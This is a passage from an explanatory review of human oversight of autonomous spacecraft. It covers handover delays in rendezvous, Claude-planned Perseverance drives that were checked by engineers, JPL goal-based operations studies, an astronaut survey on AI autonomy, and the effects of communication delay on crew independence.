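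That readiness is hard to maintain. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that this awareness tends to decline as a robot becomes more autonomous. Operators can also lose skills they rarely use. When the machine suddenly needs help, the person must first work out what is wrong, a difficulty engineers call the handover problem.

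For a chaser approaching another spacecraft, the time needed for a handover translates into distance:

distance covered during handover = closing speed × (time to understand + time to act)

If the chaser is closing at 10 centimetres per second, and the operator needs 60 seconds to understand the problem and 30 to respond, the chaser travels 9 metres in that time. A warning at 20 metres leaves some room, but one at 5 metres comes too late. It is safer for the spacecraft to stop or back away by itself first and ask for help afterwards, but this isn't always possible. In 2024 Starliner's commander had to let go of the controls close to the station while Houston reset the thrusters.

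A handover message is more useful when it includes the reason for the problem. For example, adding "because the two distance sensors differ by 4 metres" to "inspection stopped" helps an operator know where to look. Luebbers and colleagues expect such explanations to make handovers smoother.

Designers can also let the machine's share of the work change during a mission. In *adaptive* automation, the machine makes the change, for instance by taking on more work when the operator is overloaded. In *adaptable* automation, the operator chooses, as Kim did in Surface Avatar. Adaptive automation may help an operator who is too busy to change settings, but a badly timed change can leave the operator unsure who is in control. Some researchers have given a machine less autonomy than it could handle, to keep its operator aware of the situation.

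### AI plans with human checks

Ground teams that supervise distant spacecraft have more time to check decisions. In December 2025, AI planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, but people kept the power to approve them.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude and JPL engineers planned the rover's routes. The engineers first gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover. Claude then used orbital images to build each route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in a language developed for Mars rovers. The engineers tested the commands in simulation, reviewed the routes and made minor changes before sending the commands to Mars.

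In one change, the rover drivers set a more precise route through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. They had pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not received, and these showed the ripples more clearly. Their check was valuable partly because they had information that the planner lacked. Reviewers who saw only the same orbital images might have missed the problem, much as DART's collision-avoidance system used the same wrong position as its guidance system.

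Once a drive began, only the rover could have stopped itself in time. A JPL animation made from the 10 December data shows the paths the rover considered between waypoints.

The engineers estimate that using AI will halve the time needed to plan a route, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. The estimate is plausible, since checking a good route should take less time than drawing one. But two successful drives are too few to measure the time saved or how often the AI makes a serious mistake. If the plans are nearly always good, reviewers may start to check them less carefully. The simulation helps guard against this because it applies the same tests every time.

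### Giving a spacecraft goals instead of commands

Operators who approve a spacecraft's plan know in advance what it should do. If the spacecraft plans for itself, they need a way to tell it what they want and later find out what it did and why. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-year JPL study of both problems.

To express their intent, operators need to list targets, rank goals, set limits on power and data, and define success. They also need to set conditions, such as "photograph this plume only if it is still active". Software then simulates the mission many times, varying, for example, how long tasks take and whether a camera fails. It groups similar outcomes and shows how often each goal succeeds, so the team can adjust its priorities before sending them.

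After a spacecraft has chosen its own activities, operators need to know which ones it carried out, what information it used to choose them and what condition it is in. With a fixed list of commands, they can compare the result with a single prediction, but an onboard planner may produce any of many correct schedules.

A planner can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a battery loses a tenth of its capacity, and the planner drops two minor observations to save energy. The remaining activities still succeed, so operators may not notice the failing battery. Castano and colleagues propose showing operators the simulated missions that most resemble the real one, so they can spot unexpected differences in power or temperature. Where a slow radio link leaves gaps in the data, other software would estimate the missing values. The researchers also recommend adding an "autonomy engineer" who understands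 the planner and can explain its behaviour to the rest of the team.

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes a three-day exercise in which six people tried out early versions of these tools by running an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. After discovering a new plume on Triton, they told the spacecraft to photograph the plume if the onboard software found that it was still there. The organisers then made the camera reset during the observations, and the participants had to work out what had happened.

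They generally succeeded, but the tools changed how they negotiated. Adding one observation cut the chance of completing another from almost 100% to 70%, and the scientist who had wanted that other observation felt it had been compromised. Scientists usually argue about which observations to include in a plan, but here they could include all of them, so they argued about the ranking instead. A detailed forecast based on 10,000 simulated outcomes gave a 2% chance of completing all three plume observations. One scientist wanted to see such forecasts earlier, before the team spent a month arguing on the assumption that all three were impossible.

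Two of the six participants belonged to the project team, and the tools were mock-ups that an organiser operated for them. The exercise was good for finding missing features, but it cannot show how well a full team would cope with a real spacecraft over several years.

### What astronauts want

Astronauts' preferences matter because crews may refuse to use a system they do not trust. For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 123 people at NASA, 73 in the astronaut office and 50 in the office for analogue astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven began the survey in June and July 2025, and 25 finished it. Eight of the 27 had flown in space.

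None of the 25 respondents favoured full autonomy. When asked about AI's role in decisions, 16 chose collaboration between people and AI, and 14 chose decisions led by people with AI as a tool (they could pick more than one answer). They also considered four situations (managing life support, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber and responding to a hole in the hull) and generally preferred an AI assistant that carried out commands under supervision. Nearly all wanted people to be able to override it at any time, and all wanted to help develop and train the system they would use.

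The hole in the hull is a difficult case for this preference, because waiting for a person to approve each step could be fatal if air is escaping quickly. One respondent wrote that the acceptable risk depends on whether a person could step in before the AI caused harm. Another would accept a system that could not explain every decision if it had been shown to outperform people. A third wanted engineers to freeze the software before launch, so that the copy tested on the ground would behave the same way as the one in flight.

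The survey has serious limits. Anderson gives a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample, but people chose whether to reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Even a random sample of 25 could miss everyone who favoured full autonomy if they made up about one in ten of the 123. All the respondents were connected with one agency. The survey measured what people wanted, so it cannot show which arrangement would keep a crew safest.

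### Crews independent of Earth

Crews also have to share work with people on the ground. The space station depends on Mission Control for much of its daily operation. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* describes a large team of specialists who command the station, solve safety-critical problems and guide the crew through complex work in real time. Supplies can reach the station fairly quickly, and the crew can leave in an emergency. A crew on Mars would have none of these advantages, and might wait 45 minutes for the answer to a simple question.

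Delay also makes Mission Control less effective. In a 21-day simulated mission, controllers completed all their real-time tasks but only 16.7% of those with a one-way delay of 20 minutes, according to *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025). Mavrakis and colleagues cite research on the space station in which even a 50-second delay harmed crews' performance and mood. Astronauts in that research suggested giving crews more independence and reducing back-and-forth with the ground.

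Better tools can help. In May and June 2012, NASA put crews of four in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat at Johnson Space Center, with eight flight controllers supporting them. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a two-hour schedule that the crews repeated with one-way communication delays of 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds and 300 seconds. Some runs went normally, while others included equipment failures or a medical emergency.

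The crews first worked with tools like those on the space station. In later runs they had text messages, procedures that showed everyone which step the crew had reached, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended a response. Workload generally rose with communication delay. When the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with the standard tools but fell or stayed level with the new ones. Because the runs with standard tools came first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

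Station crews then tried running real equipment without help, managing a drinking-water analyser and some laptops on 22 occasions over seven months. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* that the crew and its software managed the analyser correctly 88% of the time. The software offered diagnoses, diagrams and short training lessons, and the crew could reject its advice. A 12% error rate is tolerable when experts on the ground are checking the answers, but it would be far too high for a system that supplied the crew's oxygen.

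Crews seem to like having more control. In a 105-day Mars simulation, mission control set the schedule for the first ten weeks, and the crew planned its own work for the last five, with a communication delay. *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* reports that the crew welcomed the change, met its goals and had no adverse effects. But the crew already had ten weeks' experience when it took over the planning. Frank and colleagues also note that the simulation included no system failures, which would have been the hardest test of the crew's independence.

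The strongest objection to independent crews is that a few people cannot replace Mission Control's expertise. Keeping eight controllers on duty all week takes 8 × 168 = 1,344 hours of work. Four astronauts who each work 50 hours a week have only 200 hours in total, and they also have their own jobs. Four people also could not know every system as well as specialists who have spent years on one of them. Frank and colleagues accept this objection and conclude that the vehicle must take over more of the work.

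Software can monitor thousands of readings day and night and recommend known repairs, but it is less likely to solve a fault that nobody foresaw. For such faults, a crew would still need specialists on Earth, who could study the problem for days if the crew and the software could keep the ship safe in the meantime.

If a mission like STS-49 took place near Mars, the crew would have time to wait 45 minutes for each reply about catching the satellite by hand, but far less time to get help with the failed burn calculation.
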